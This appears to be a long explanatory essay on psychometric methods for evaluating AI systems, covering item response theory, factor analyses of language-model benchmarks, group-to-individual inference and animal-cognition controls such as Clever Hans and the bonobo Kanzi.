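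Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran such simulations under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods. The classical methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' capabilities weren't normally distributed. Language models' capabilities often aren't normally distributed, because they can cluster or be skewed.

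*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which analyses coding agents, reports that Jiang and colleagues found the methods recovered item parameters poorly with 30 test-takers. They advise researchers to simulate data from their own fitted model before trusting its estimates. Thirty is a realistic number of test-takers for AI, and the study described earlier that fitted four parameters per item had only 12 language models.

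Large samples give much more stable estimates of question difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 openly available language models at random into two halves and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. This is strong evidence that sampling error was small, but not that the difficulties would hold for a later generation of models, since both halves came from the same population, with the same model families.

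### What factor analyses of language models have found

Several researchers have used factor analysis to estimate how many separate capabilities language models have. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed their study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first of this kind. It covered 29 GPT-3-era models and 27 tasks. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the researchers labelled them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, which they attributed to the small sample, though a Bayesian method gave similar factors.

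A factor can depend heavily on a few systems. In one set of published scores, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.04 and most of the others were below zero. Those two related models account for more than three quarters of the variation in the reasoning scores. Without them, the analysis might have found a different reasoning factor, or none.

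Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 language models' scores on 12 tests. They expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, as in a leading theory of human intelligence. That structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they revised it based on the data. The revised structure had a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50%. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the difference may partly reflect more reliable scores and a narrower range of tests, none of which involved spatial ability. Because they chose the final structure after seeing the data, it needs confirmation on a new sample.

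*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis, has the largest of these samples, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems.

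| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors with 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 65.6%, plus a narrower factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |

These studies disagree on the number of factors, but they used different tests as well as different models, so we can't attribute the disagreement to the models alone. Ilić and Gignac kept the tests the same and repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models, using looser rules for excluding similar models. They got much the same results, which suggests that the choice of rules didn't matter much, but all three samples came from one leaderboard in March 2024.

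### Is the general factor just size?

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values learned in training. Larger models tend to do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor, with diminishing returns as models grew.

Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion and stands in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 4,395 models gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then fitted a different statistical model, which let size influence capabilities and assumed an S-shaped rather than straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores. In this analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

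However, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relationship but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of shape therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. In a more direct test of the idea, Kearns subtracted the effect of size from every score, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

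Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and kept the general factor. They found that it increased reliably with model size, even after they allowed for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained. But one narrower ability, skill at following instructions, depended on training choices and showed no significant effect of size once they separated out the general factor.

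The disagreement is partly about how to interpret size. If bigger networks become better at almost everything, then size is a cause of general ability, and subtracting its effect removes some of the ability too. Older children know more words than younger ones, and their larger vocabulary is real even though age predicts it. Either way, the strength of the general factor should depend on which models are in the sample. The models Burnell and colleagues analysed ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, and a sample of models of similar size would probably have a weaker general factor.

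### Why AI systems are an unusual population

Standard psychometric methods treat test-takers as independent members of a population, but Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and models that had since disappeared from the site. Even unrelated developers train on much of the same internet text, so their models may share gaps in knowledge.

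Adding five copies of the third system to the original group of three lowers its standardised score from 1.22 to 0.54. Linking can correct this shift, but not the false precision that duplicates create. Six copies that all fail an item provide little more evidence about its difficulty than one copy does, yet a standard model treats them as six independent results. A large family of related systems can also distort a factor analysis, because whatever sets that family apart may look like a major dimension of ability.

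To test how much such features of the leaderboard affected its ranking, Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by general factor after adjusting for size, training type and contributor. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. Some of this change comes from ranking by the general factor instead of the average score. Still, the result suggests that a leaderboard can get the broad order of models roughly right without reliably showing which one is best.

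The population of models is also incomplete and changes quickly. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The leaderboard that Kearns and Hardy's team used stopped accepting entries in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't cover the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. Their results describe openly available models up to that date, so applying them to the leading systems of late 2026 would be a large extrapolation.

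A new system is hardest to place when it is better than every earlier one. The most informative items for such a system are ones that no earlier system solved, but those failures show only that the items are hard, not how hard. If the best earlier system has an ability of 1, every earlier system would almost certainly fail an item whether its difficulty was 5 or 50. The new system's estimate therefore depends heavily on priors and on the few items that the next-best systems sometimes solve. The estimate for the newest system, often the one people most want to know about, may change considerably once comparable systems arrive.

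Sühr and colleagues question what would count as a representative sample of language models. They suggest that the field may need measurement methods that stay valid without a defined population.

### Tests calibrated on people

The reference population changes most when researchers give an AI system a test designed for people. Test designers choose and score the items of an intelligence or personality test using the answers of a human sample. Sühr and colleagues argue that the results don't measure the same trait in a language model unless someone shows that the items work in the same way for both. The technical term for this condition is *measurement invariance*:

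$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here X is the answer to an item, ξ (xi) is the level of the trait, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of answers. The equation requires test-takers with the same trait level to have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group.

A model's score on a personality questionnaire can look human without meaning what a person's score means. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every statement, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2, and the model's average for extraversion is 3. In one human sample, the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks typical even though its answers contradict each other. Sühr and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models do give answers of this kind.

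Ability tests can also fail to carry over from one population to another. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten language models a version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion reasoning test. The models did better when the patterns were in text than in images. People seem to find the text harder. Nine volunteers got 43% right on the multiple-choice text version, while an earlier study reported 81% for people on the images. The two human groups were different and one was very small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the researchers saw the same reversal more broadly when they compared which versions of three cognitive tests were hard for people and for models. Only the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, correlated with people's about as well as people's results correlated with one another. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative, so difficulties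 estimated from human answers would have poorly predicted which versions were hard for them.

A model's answers to human tests still show which problems it solved, and Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They object to drawing further conclusions from a score on a human test. Such conclusions would also have been wrong for Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program. They warn that reports of language models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust in AI, and mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

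## Does a capability found across many systems exist inside each one?

A capability found across many systems does not necessarily exist inside each one. Factor analysis and IRT find latent variables by comparing systems, so those variables describe how systems differ and may not correspond to anything inside a particular system. Psychologists have long argued about the same question in people. They distinguish *between-subject* variation (differences between people) from *within-subject* variation (differences in one person at different times or under different conditions).

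*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a latent variable fitted to differences between people can explain those differences but does not explain how any one person produces an answer.

### Einstein's intelligence

The claim that Einstein couldn't have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence treats intelligence as a cause inside him. But the evidence for a general factor of intelligence comes from testing many people and finding that those who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

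To show the gap, Borsboom and colleagues described how Einstein might answer an IQ test question in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, recalls how addition works and tries out a few rules. Then he notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps remembers the name Fibonacci, and writes 13. This description includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence isn't one of the steps.

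Borsboom and colleagues argue that "intelligence" is not shorthand for all the steps together in the way that temperature is shorthand for the motion of many molecules. The same process lies behind every thermometer reading, they say, whereas people with equal intelligence may think in different ways. Two of them may fail the same item, one because he can't remember the patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his mind. Language models could differ like this too. One might write 13 because the series was in its training text, and another because it added 5 and 8, but both answers would be scored as correct.

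Treating a between-subject result as a fact about one person is a *fallacy of division*, which means assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Genes may account for 90% of the variation in height in a population, but that doesn't make 90% of your own height genetic. Similarly, Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 language models, but that doesn't mean 75% of any one model's right answers come from a general ability.

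Borsboom and colleagues think that when we say Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, we are really comparing him with other people. A between-subject study supports the prediction that a less intelligent person taking the test in Einstein's place would have scored lower, but it provides no evidence about what would happen if Einstein himself changed.

Height is different because making Einstein taller has the same effect as replacing him with a taller person. If he puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same library shelf as someone who was already that tall. We can also measure his height without comparing him to anyone. Borsboom and colleagues argue that between-subject studies can't show that intelligence works like this, even if researchers replicate them a thousand times, though they don't rule out that it could.

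### What a 70% chance means for one person

Item response theory (IRT) has the same problem. Suppose a model gives John a 70% chance of solving an item. This could mean that John would succeed on 70% of independent attempts, or that 70% of people with his ability would always solve the item and the rest never would. Since each person normally answers an item only once, the results would look the same.

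We can apply the 70% to John himself only if we assume *local homogeneity*, which means that the statistical model has the same form within each person as across people. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the others in a latent variable model. Borsboom and colleagues regard it as untestable in people, because we would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. An evaluator can do the equivalent with most language models by starting a new session for each attempt.

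Repeated attempts would show whether a particular system has a 70% chance of succeeding on a particular item, but not whether its mathematical and linguistic abilities depend on one underlying ability, as a factor analysis of many systems might suggest.

### How one factor can fit a group whose members differ

The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues studied this problem by simulating people whose scores had different structures. One person's scores depended on a single factor, another's on two, and so on. They then fitted an ordinary factor model to everyone's scores at a single moment. Borsboom and colleagues report that a model with one or two factors fitted the group excellently, even when most of its members had a different structure.

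A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone's test scores depend on one factor that rises and falls from day to day, but that the loadings vary from person to person. As before, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four kinds of people are equally common:

| Loading on mathematics | Loading on vocabulary | Correlation within that person over time |
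|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

If these people all have the same average scores and the same spread, testing a large group of them on one day will give a correlation of 0.36, the average of the last column. A single factor with loadings of 0.6 on both tests predicts the same correlation, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mixture, since every pair would correlate at 0.36. The one-factor model therefore fits the group perfectly, although nobody in the group has loadings of 0.6.

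Loadings also vary between real people. *Improving the comparability of momentary affect assessments and accounting for item-specific effects* covers five datasets in which people repeatedly reported negative feelings. The researchers let each person have their own loadings on a "negative affect" factor, and the middle 95% of these ranged from about 0.1 to 3.5. They concluded that the factor doesn't mean the same thing for everyone.

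### When group results apply to individuals

Molenaar (2015) explains the problem in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* using *ergodicity*, a concept from the mathematics of processes that change over time. In an ergodic process, following one member for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many members at once. The normally distributed processes that Molenaar considers must meet two conditions to be ergodic.

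One condition is *stationarity*, which means that the process stays the same over time. Its average must be constant, it must have no cycles, and the relation between two measurements may depend only on how far apart in time they are. A child learning to read violates this condition because her scores keep rising. Molenaar points out that learning and development almost always violate it.

The other condition is *homogeneity*, which means that every individual follows the same process. In a factor analysis, this requires everyone to have the same number of factors, the same loadings and the same amount of measurement error. The four kinds of people in the table violate this condition.

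A language model with fixed weights comes closer to stationarity than a child does, at least until its developer updates it. Homogeneity is more doubtful, because developers can reach the same score with different data and training methods.

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) reanalysed six samples with repeated measurements of moods, symptoms or heart activity to find out how far real people are from ergodicity. In one sample, 78 people rated their feelings and behaviour four times a day for 30 days. The researchers calculated each correlation across the 78 people at each of 78 moments, and also across all the moments in each person's data.

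Averages carried over well. For 14 of the 15 variables in the six samples, the two methods gave means that didn't differ significantly. Correlations carried over much less well, as these results from the 78 people show, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Pair of variables | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
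| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |

People who were more depressed than others were usually more worried too. But in some individuals, depressed mood and worry had little or no tendency to rise and fall together. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that a few people even tended to avoid things less when they were more afraid.

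Across all six samples, the two methods gave similar average correlations in four of nine comparisons. The individual correlations were more spread out in every comparison, with standard deviations 2.1 to 4 times as large. Fisher and colleagues call this a variance up to four times larger, but the figure is a ratio of standard deviations.

Chance accounts for only a small part of the spread in correlations. If everyone had the same underlying correlation of about 0.47, chance would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 with about 130 ratings per person. The actual standard deviation was 0.23, or 0.22 after the researchers removed the carry-over from one rating to the next.

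Moods change more from day to day than abilities do, so evidence from moods may exaggerate the problem for abilities. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports a study that repeatedly tested people's perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory. In the average within-person results, perceptual speed had a loading of 0.55 on a general factor. When the researchers removed long-term trends from the scores, this fell to −0.06, while the loadings for episodic memory and working memory were 0.82 and 1.00. So on days when people's working memory was better than usual, their perceptual speed was typically no better than usual.

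### When the group trend runs the other way

Between-subject and within-subject results can even have opposite signs. Suppose we test two AI systems, each with a short and a long limit on its answers.

| System | Words per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% |
| A | 200 | 70% |
| B | 50 | 80% |
| B | 100 | 90% |

For each system, doubling the length of its answers raises its score by 10 points. But system A, which gives longer answers than system B, scores lower on average. A averages 150 words and 65%, while B averages 75 words and 85%. A developer who saw only these averages might cut A's answers from 200 words to 100 to try to improve its score, which would instead fall from 70% to 60%.

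The averages are misleading because B is both more capable and more concise. Typing is a real example of the same reversal. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

### Can group results still teach us about individuals?

Molenaar and Campbell (2009) wrote in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that group results apply to individuals only on rare occasions. *Statistics is not measurement* goes further and calls between-individual variation "uninformative" about variation within individuals.

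Group results can apply to individuals without full ergodicity if researchers account for the differences that matter, as Adolf and Fried argued in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues. A randomised trial is one way to do this. In the example of systems A and B, a researcher could assign the short or long limit at random in each run. The long runs would average 80% and the short ones 70%, and this 10-point difference is the correct effect for both systems. However, a trial guarantees only the average effect, which would also be 10 points if the long limit raised one system's score by 30 points and lowered the other's by 10.

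*Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) describes another way the two levels can partly agree. If test items relate to a latent variable in the same way for every person and at every time, the variable can mean the same thing at both levels, even if people differ in how it changes. This extends the measurement invariance discussed earlier to individuals and moments.

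Group results can also help when nobody can run a trial. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer comes largely from comparing different people. They recommend an indirect inference in which researchers write down a precise theory of what happens inside individuals, work out or simulate the group patterns it would produce, and reject it if the real patterns differ. For instance, a theory of human thought should be able to produce the positive correlations psychologists find between people's scores on different cognitive tests.

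The positive correlations between language models' test scores likewise rule out some theories, but they are consistent with very different ones. Each model may have some machinery that it uses on every test, or it may have many separate skills that all improve when its developer spends more on training. Either way, models that are good at one test would tend to be good at others.

### Must a cause act inside someone?

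The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 to the idea that a latent variable could cause differences between people without being a cause within any of them. He used Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would also change Y. He argued that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and so in at least one person. If general intelligence causes differences in test scores, then changing at least one person's intelligence must be able to change that person's scores.

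Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that John's position on a general factor can change in two ways. Suppose John is at 1, one standard deviation above the average. He would drop to 0 if he became less able, or if he stayed the same and the population's average rose by one standard deviation. His test scores fall relative to everyone else's in both cases, but he changes only in the first. The third system in the earlier standardisation example dropped only because the population changed. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France if he had ridden the same race and someone else had ridden faster.

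Borsboom shows that a purely between-subject cause is coherent, but he doesn't find that interpretation desirable or plausible. He says that if it were true, research on the genes for intelligence or the effect of antidepressants on depression would hardly make sense. Weinberger's argument therefore applies to most people who use these factors, because they take the factors to be something inside the individual. Anyone who explains one AI system's answers by its level on a general factor is making a claim about that system and needs evidence from it.

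### Intervening on a single AI system

For people, such evidence can come from testing the same person repeatedly. Borsboom and colleagues call a construct *locally homogeneous* if the same latent variable explains both the differences between people and the changes within each person, as might be true of mood. They call it *locally heterogeneous* if its structure differs from person to person, and *locally irrelevant* if it hardly changes within people and so explains only the differences between them. They expected very stable traits to be locally irrelevant.

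A language model with fixed weights is an extreme case of stability. If we gave it the same tests every day, its scores would vary only by chance, so there would be no correlations between tests for a factor to explain, however long we observed it.

But researchers can change an AI system in ways that would be impossible or unethical with a person. They can limit its reasoning time, train it further, compress it or disable parts of its network, and then see which scores change together. This lets them check whether a general factor works like height.

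A developer can't tell from loadings alone whether a general factor found across many systems works the same way inside one. Suppose the factor has loadings of 0.9 on mathematics and 0.6 on translation. If it does work the same way inside one system, raising it by one standard deviation should raise that system's mathematics score by 0.9 standard deviations and its translation score by 0.6. The changed system should then perform like one that was already at the higher level.

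One experiment wouldn't settle the question. Extra training in mathematics might raise the mathematics score and leave the translation score unchanged. This could mean that the system has no general ability, or only that the training improved skills specific to mathematics. Random damage to the network would probably lower every score even if all the system's skills were separate, much as a power cut stops every machine in a factory. The evidence for a general ability would be more convincing if several very different interventions changed the scores in the proportions that the loadings predict.

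*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) applies a related method to *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways rather than capabilities. The researchers altered the behaviour of three language models through prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, producing 73 to 89 variants of each. They then ran a separate factor analysis on each model's variants, so the correlations came from changes to one model instead of differences between unrelated ones.

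Each of the three models had three factors, and these closely matched across models. Every match scored at least 0.92 on a measure of similarity between loadings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.85 conventionally counts as the same factor. This is evidence that the three models' tendencies share a structure, which is the homogeneity that between-subject studies have to assume.

The evidence is limited. Two of the three models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, so their similarity is less surprising than it would be between unrelated models. The statistical test for the number of factors supported three factors in only two of the models. The structure may also depend on which behaviours the researchers chose to alter. And a shared structure of tendencies doesn't show that a general capability exists inside each model. Testing that would require running similar experiments with scores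 on tests of mathematics, translation and other abilities, and comparing the resulting factors with those found across many systems.

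## How do researchers establish what a single animal can do?

Most studies of animal minds have too few subjects for a factor analysis. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) cite a median sample of seven in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*. Researchers therefore often test each animal many times and vary the task to find out what its successes depend on.

Suppose a biscuit is hidden under one of two cups and a dog picks the right one. The dog may remember where the biscuit went, but it may also smell the biscuit or react to the person who hid it. Researchers can make smell useless by rubbing biscuit on both cups, and they can prevent human cues by having someone who doesn't know where the biscuit is run the test. If the dog still chooses correctly after both changes, memory becomes a much better explanation.

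A failure needs checking too, because the dog may not be hungry, or may be unable to see the cups or knock them over. A version of the test with the biscuit in plain view would show whether the dog can do everything the task requires except remember.

### Clever Hans

The best-known warning about unnoticed cues concerns Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany who answered questions by tapping his hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards. Observers first suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could answer even when the trainer was away. In 1904 a board investigated and concluded that his abilities were genuine.

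The trainer's absence ruled out a trick by the trainer, but other questioners could have been giving the answers away unintentionally. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this by using questioners who didn't know the answer and keeping Hans from seeing the questioner's face. A horse that could do arithmetic would have coped with both changes, but Hans failed. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans was reading people's faces to know when to stop tapping. Hans could do this even when Pfungst tried not to give anything away.

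Scientists have since designed apparatus that limits contact between animal and experimenter, as *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* explains. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many papers still passed peer review without proper controls for cueing. In one study Beran had just reviewed, the same person set up each trial, watched the animal choose and recorded the choice.

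An animal's errors can also help show whether it is following cues from experimenters. In *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)*, baboons chose between two amounts of food while the experimenters knew exactly how much was in each cup. Cues from the experimenters should have helped equally with every pair of amounts, but the baboons' accuracy depended on the ratio between the amounts, as we would expect if they were estimating the quantities themselves.

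### Learning a rule or memorising examples

An animal can also solve a task by a method the researcher didn't intend. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then, after a short delay, had to pick the same picture from several. They got more than 90% right. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate responses rather than the general rule "choose the one that matches", so what they had learned would be no help with a new picture.

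How an animal solves a task can depend on how many pictures are used. In a similar task, pigeons memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures but learned the rule with up to 768. Testing an animal on new pictures is therefore a standard way to find out whether it has memorised the answers or learned the rule.

New materials can also rule out cues within the pictures. Macaques that seem to count dots may be comparing the total dark area. If the researcher keeps the area constant, pictures with more dots must have smaller dots, so the monkeys could go by dot size instead. Brannon and Terrace (2000) used seven sets of pictures to rule out such shortcuts.

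### One bonobo and two hidden people

Carvajal and Krupenye (2025), in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, combined these methods to study a single bonobo, 42-year-old Kanzi. Their work extends research on *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. They wanted to know whether Kanzi could keep track of two hidden people at once, including who was where.

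Two of Kanzi's caregivers hid behind two of three barriers while he watched. An experimenter then showed him a photo of one of them, put it away and asked where she was, and Kanzi pointed. Before these tests, he had practised with both caregivers in view until he chose correctly in at least 10 of 12 trials in two consecutive sessions. This showed that he could match a photo to a person and point to her, so a lack of those skills could not explain a failure when the caregivers were hidden.

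Kanzi pointed to the right barrier in 35 of 60 trials, or 58%, when guessing would have given 33%. Guessing would produce a result that far from 33% less than one time in a thousand. Carvajal and Krupenye then compared the details of his answers with those that several simpler strategies would have produced.

| Simpler explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He always tracked the same person | Good results for one caregiver only | 17 of 30 right for one, 18 of 30 for the other |
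| He tracked one person, not always the same one, and guessed when asked about the other | Mistakes mainly at the empty barrier | 7 of 25 mistakes at the empty barrier |
| He knew which barrier was empty and guessed between the other two | Half right when he avoided the empty barrier | 35 of 53 right |
| He learned the answers during the test | Improvement over time | No improvement |

Kanzi might still have been pointing to where he last saw each person, without any idea that that person was still there. In a second experiment, the barriers moved sideways after the caregivers had hidden, and the caregivers moved with them. One barrier ended up where another had been, so pointing to the old place would often have been wrong. Kanzi got 33 of 60 right.

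A third experiment used two barriers and a curtain, so Kanzi could locate the caregivers only by their voices. He found one of them in 25 of 30 trials and the other in 16 of 30, about what guessing would give. He could apparently match a photo to a voice for at least one person.

None of the simple strategies can fully explain these results, though Kanzi may have mixed several. In 18 of his 25 mistakes in the first experiment, he chose the other caregiver's barrier. He seems to have had a better idea of which barrier was empty than of who was behind the other two.

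Cueing is harder to exclude. The experimenter who questioned Kanzi knew the right answer, though they sat still and looked straight ahead while Kanzi chose. A second person, who didn't know the answers, scored his choices from short silent clips, which protects against biased scoring but not against cues. A stricter test would have used a questioner who hadn't seen the caregivers hide. However, the voice experiment is some evidence against cueing. The questioner knew where both caregivers were, so cues should have helped Kanzi find both, but he reliably found only one.

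Researchers can also make such tasks harder in steps. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* reports a test in which an experimenter hid an object under a cup and then swapped the cups twice. A rook called Leo chose correctly in 6 of 6 trials when only empty cups moved, 10 of 12 when the cup with the object moved once, and 3 of 6 when it moved twice. As with system A in the earlier example, the pattern of failures is more informative than the total. But with so few trials per level, chance could easily explain part of Leo's decline.

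### Can an animal work out that B comes before D?

If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Anna must be taller than Carl. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*. To test it in animals, researchers invent an order for a set of pictures, A to E, and show them in neighbouring pairs: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. Choosing the earlier picture earns a reward. Once the animal reliably chooses correctly, researchers show it pairs of pictures it has never seen together.

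The most important of these pairs is B and D. Choosing A has always earned a reward and choosing E never has, so an animal could get any pair with A or E right just by remembering that. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* points out that B and D have earned rewards equally often.

Squirrel monkeys in the first animal study of transitive inference did about as well as four-year-old children, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017). Researchers have since reported some form of it in at least 20 species.

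One simpler explanation is *value transfer*. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes this theory, in which a picture gains some value from appearing next to one that earns a reward. B would gain more value than D because B appeared next to A, which was always right, while D appeared next to C, which was right only half the time.

Suppose the pictures' own values are 1 for A, 0.5 for B, C and D, and 0 for E. Suppose also that each picture gains a tenth of the own value of the picture that beats it. B then totals 0.6 and D totals 0.55, so an animal that prefers higher values will choose B over D without working out anything about the order.

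Lazareva and Wasserman tested this with pigeons. After ordinary training, they gave the birds hundreds of extra trials in which choosing D over E earned a reward. If the D and E pair came up nine times as often as the C and D pair, D's own value would rise to 0.9 and its total to 0.95, far above B's. A pigeon that relied on value should then prefer D to B, while one that knew the order should still choose B.

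The pigeons chose B as reliably as pigeons that had trained equally on all pairs. When Lazareva and Wasserman simulated several reward-based theories, including value transfer, the extra trials either reduced performance to chance or produced a strong initial preference for D.

Jensen, Alkan and colleagues ran a related test with three macaques and ordered lists of seven pictures. Each session had 760 trials, used new pictures and began with 40 trials of the last two pictures in the order, F and G. The monkeys soon chose F about 90% of the time. They then saw F paired with new pictures from earlier in the order. If past rewards controlled their choices, they should have preferred F, but they chose it less than half the time from the first such trial. College students doing the same task chose F about 80% of the time at first, though they quickly corrected this.

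The macaques' choices can't have depended only on how often picture F had earned a reward. But each monkey completed between 20 and 76 sessions, and every session began with the last two pictures, so the monkeys could have learned to avoid whichever pictures they saw first. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues attribute the result to general knowledge of how the task works.

Pairs from the middle of the list provide better evidence of inference. When the monkeys first saw wider pairs such as B and D, they were still close to chance on most neighbouring pairs from the middle. Even so, they did better on pairs that were farther apart in the order. Memorised answers can't explain this *symbolic distance effect*, because the monkeys had never seen the wider pairs before.

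Macaques can also carry an order from one task to another. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to touch all the pictures on a screen in the right order, with a reward only at the end. When the monkeys were then tested on pairs of pictures from the same list, they did better from the start. Every picture had been part of every rewarded sequence, so the monkeys could not have learned which picture came first from how often each was rewarded.

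The same behaviour can have a different explanation in another species. According to *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, bees given similar training with smells chose based on how strongly they associated each smell with reward.

### Choosing between the remaining explanations

No set of experiments can rule out every alternative. When a reward-based theory fails, someone can often adjust it to fit the new result. Many animal researchers have followed *Morgan's Canon*, which recommends explaining behaviour by "lower" mental abilities, such as learned associations, when these are enough.

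The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports that many philosophers reject this principle, partly because it is often unclear which abilities are lower. A bias towards simple explanations may also lead researchers to miss abilities that an animal has.

Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend looking for an ability's *signatures*, the characteristic pattern of errors, limits and biases it produces, instead of asking only whether the animal succeeds. The symbolic distance effect is one possible signature. A good explanation has to account for the errors as well as the successes, which narrows the range of possible explanations.

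### From one animal to its species

Kanzi's 58% in the first experiment has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 71%. More trials would narrow this range but would not show how many other bonobos could do the same. The researchers began training four others but stopped after 2 to 11 sessions. Two never started pointing at people, and the other two made little progress in matching people to photos before the research trip ended. None of the four took the hiding tests, so we don't know whether they could have tracked the caregivers.

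Kanzi was also unusual because he had taken part in research on ape language and could point, use symbols and respond to spoken English. Carvajal and Krupenye believe this experience helped him communicate his answers but did not give him the ability to track people. They note that wild vervet monkeys can track at least one companion who is out of sight. This makes their view plausible, but confirming it would require a test that bonobos without Kanzi's training could take.

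One clear success can show that an ability is possible for a species. A failure is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because results often depend on the set-up. Chimpanzees in earlier studies had trouble keeping track of two identical objects hidden among five or seven places, and they had to find both. Kanzi had to find one of two people or objects that looked different, and most of his tests used three hiding places. Any of these differences could have made his task easier.

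Upbringing also affects performance. *Chimpanzees' (Pan troglodytes) problem-solving skills are influenced by housing facility* cites a finding that hand-raised parakeets do better on object permanence tasks than parent-raised ones.

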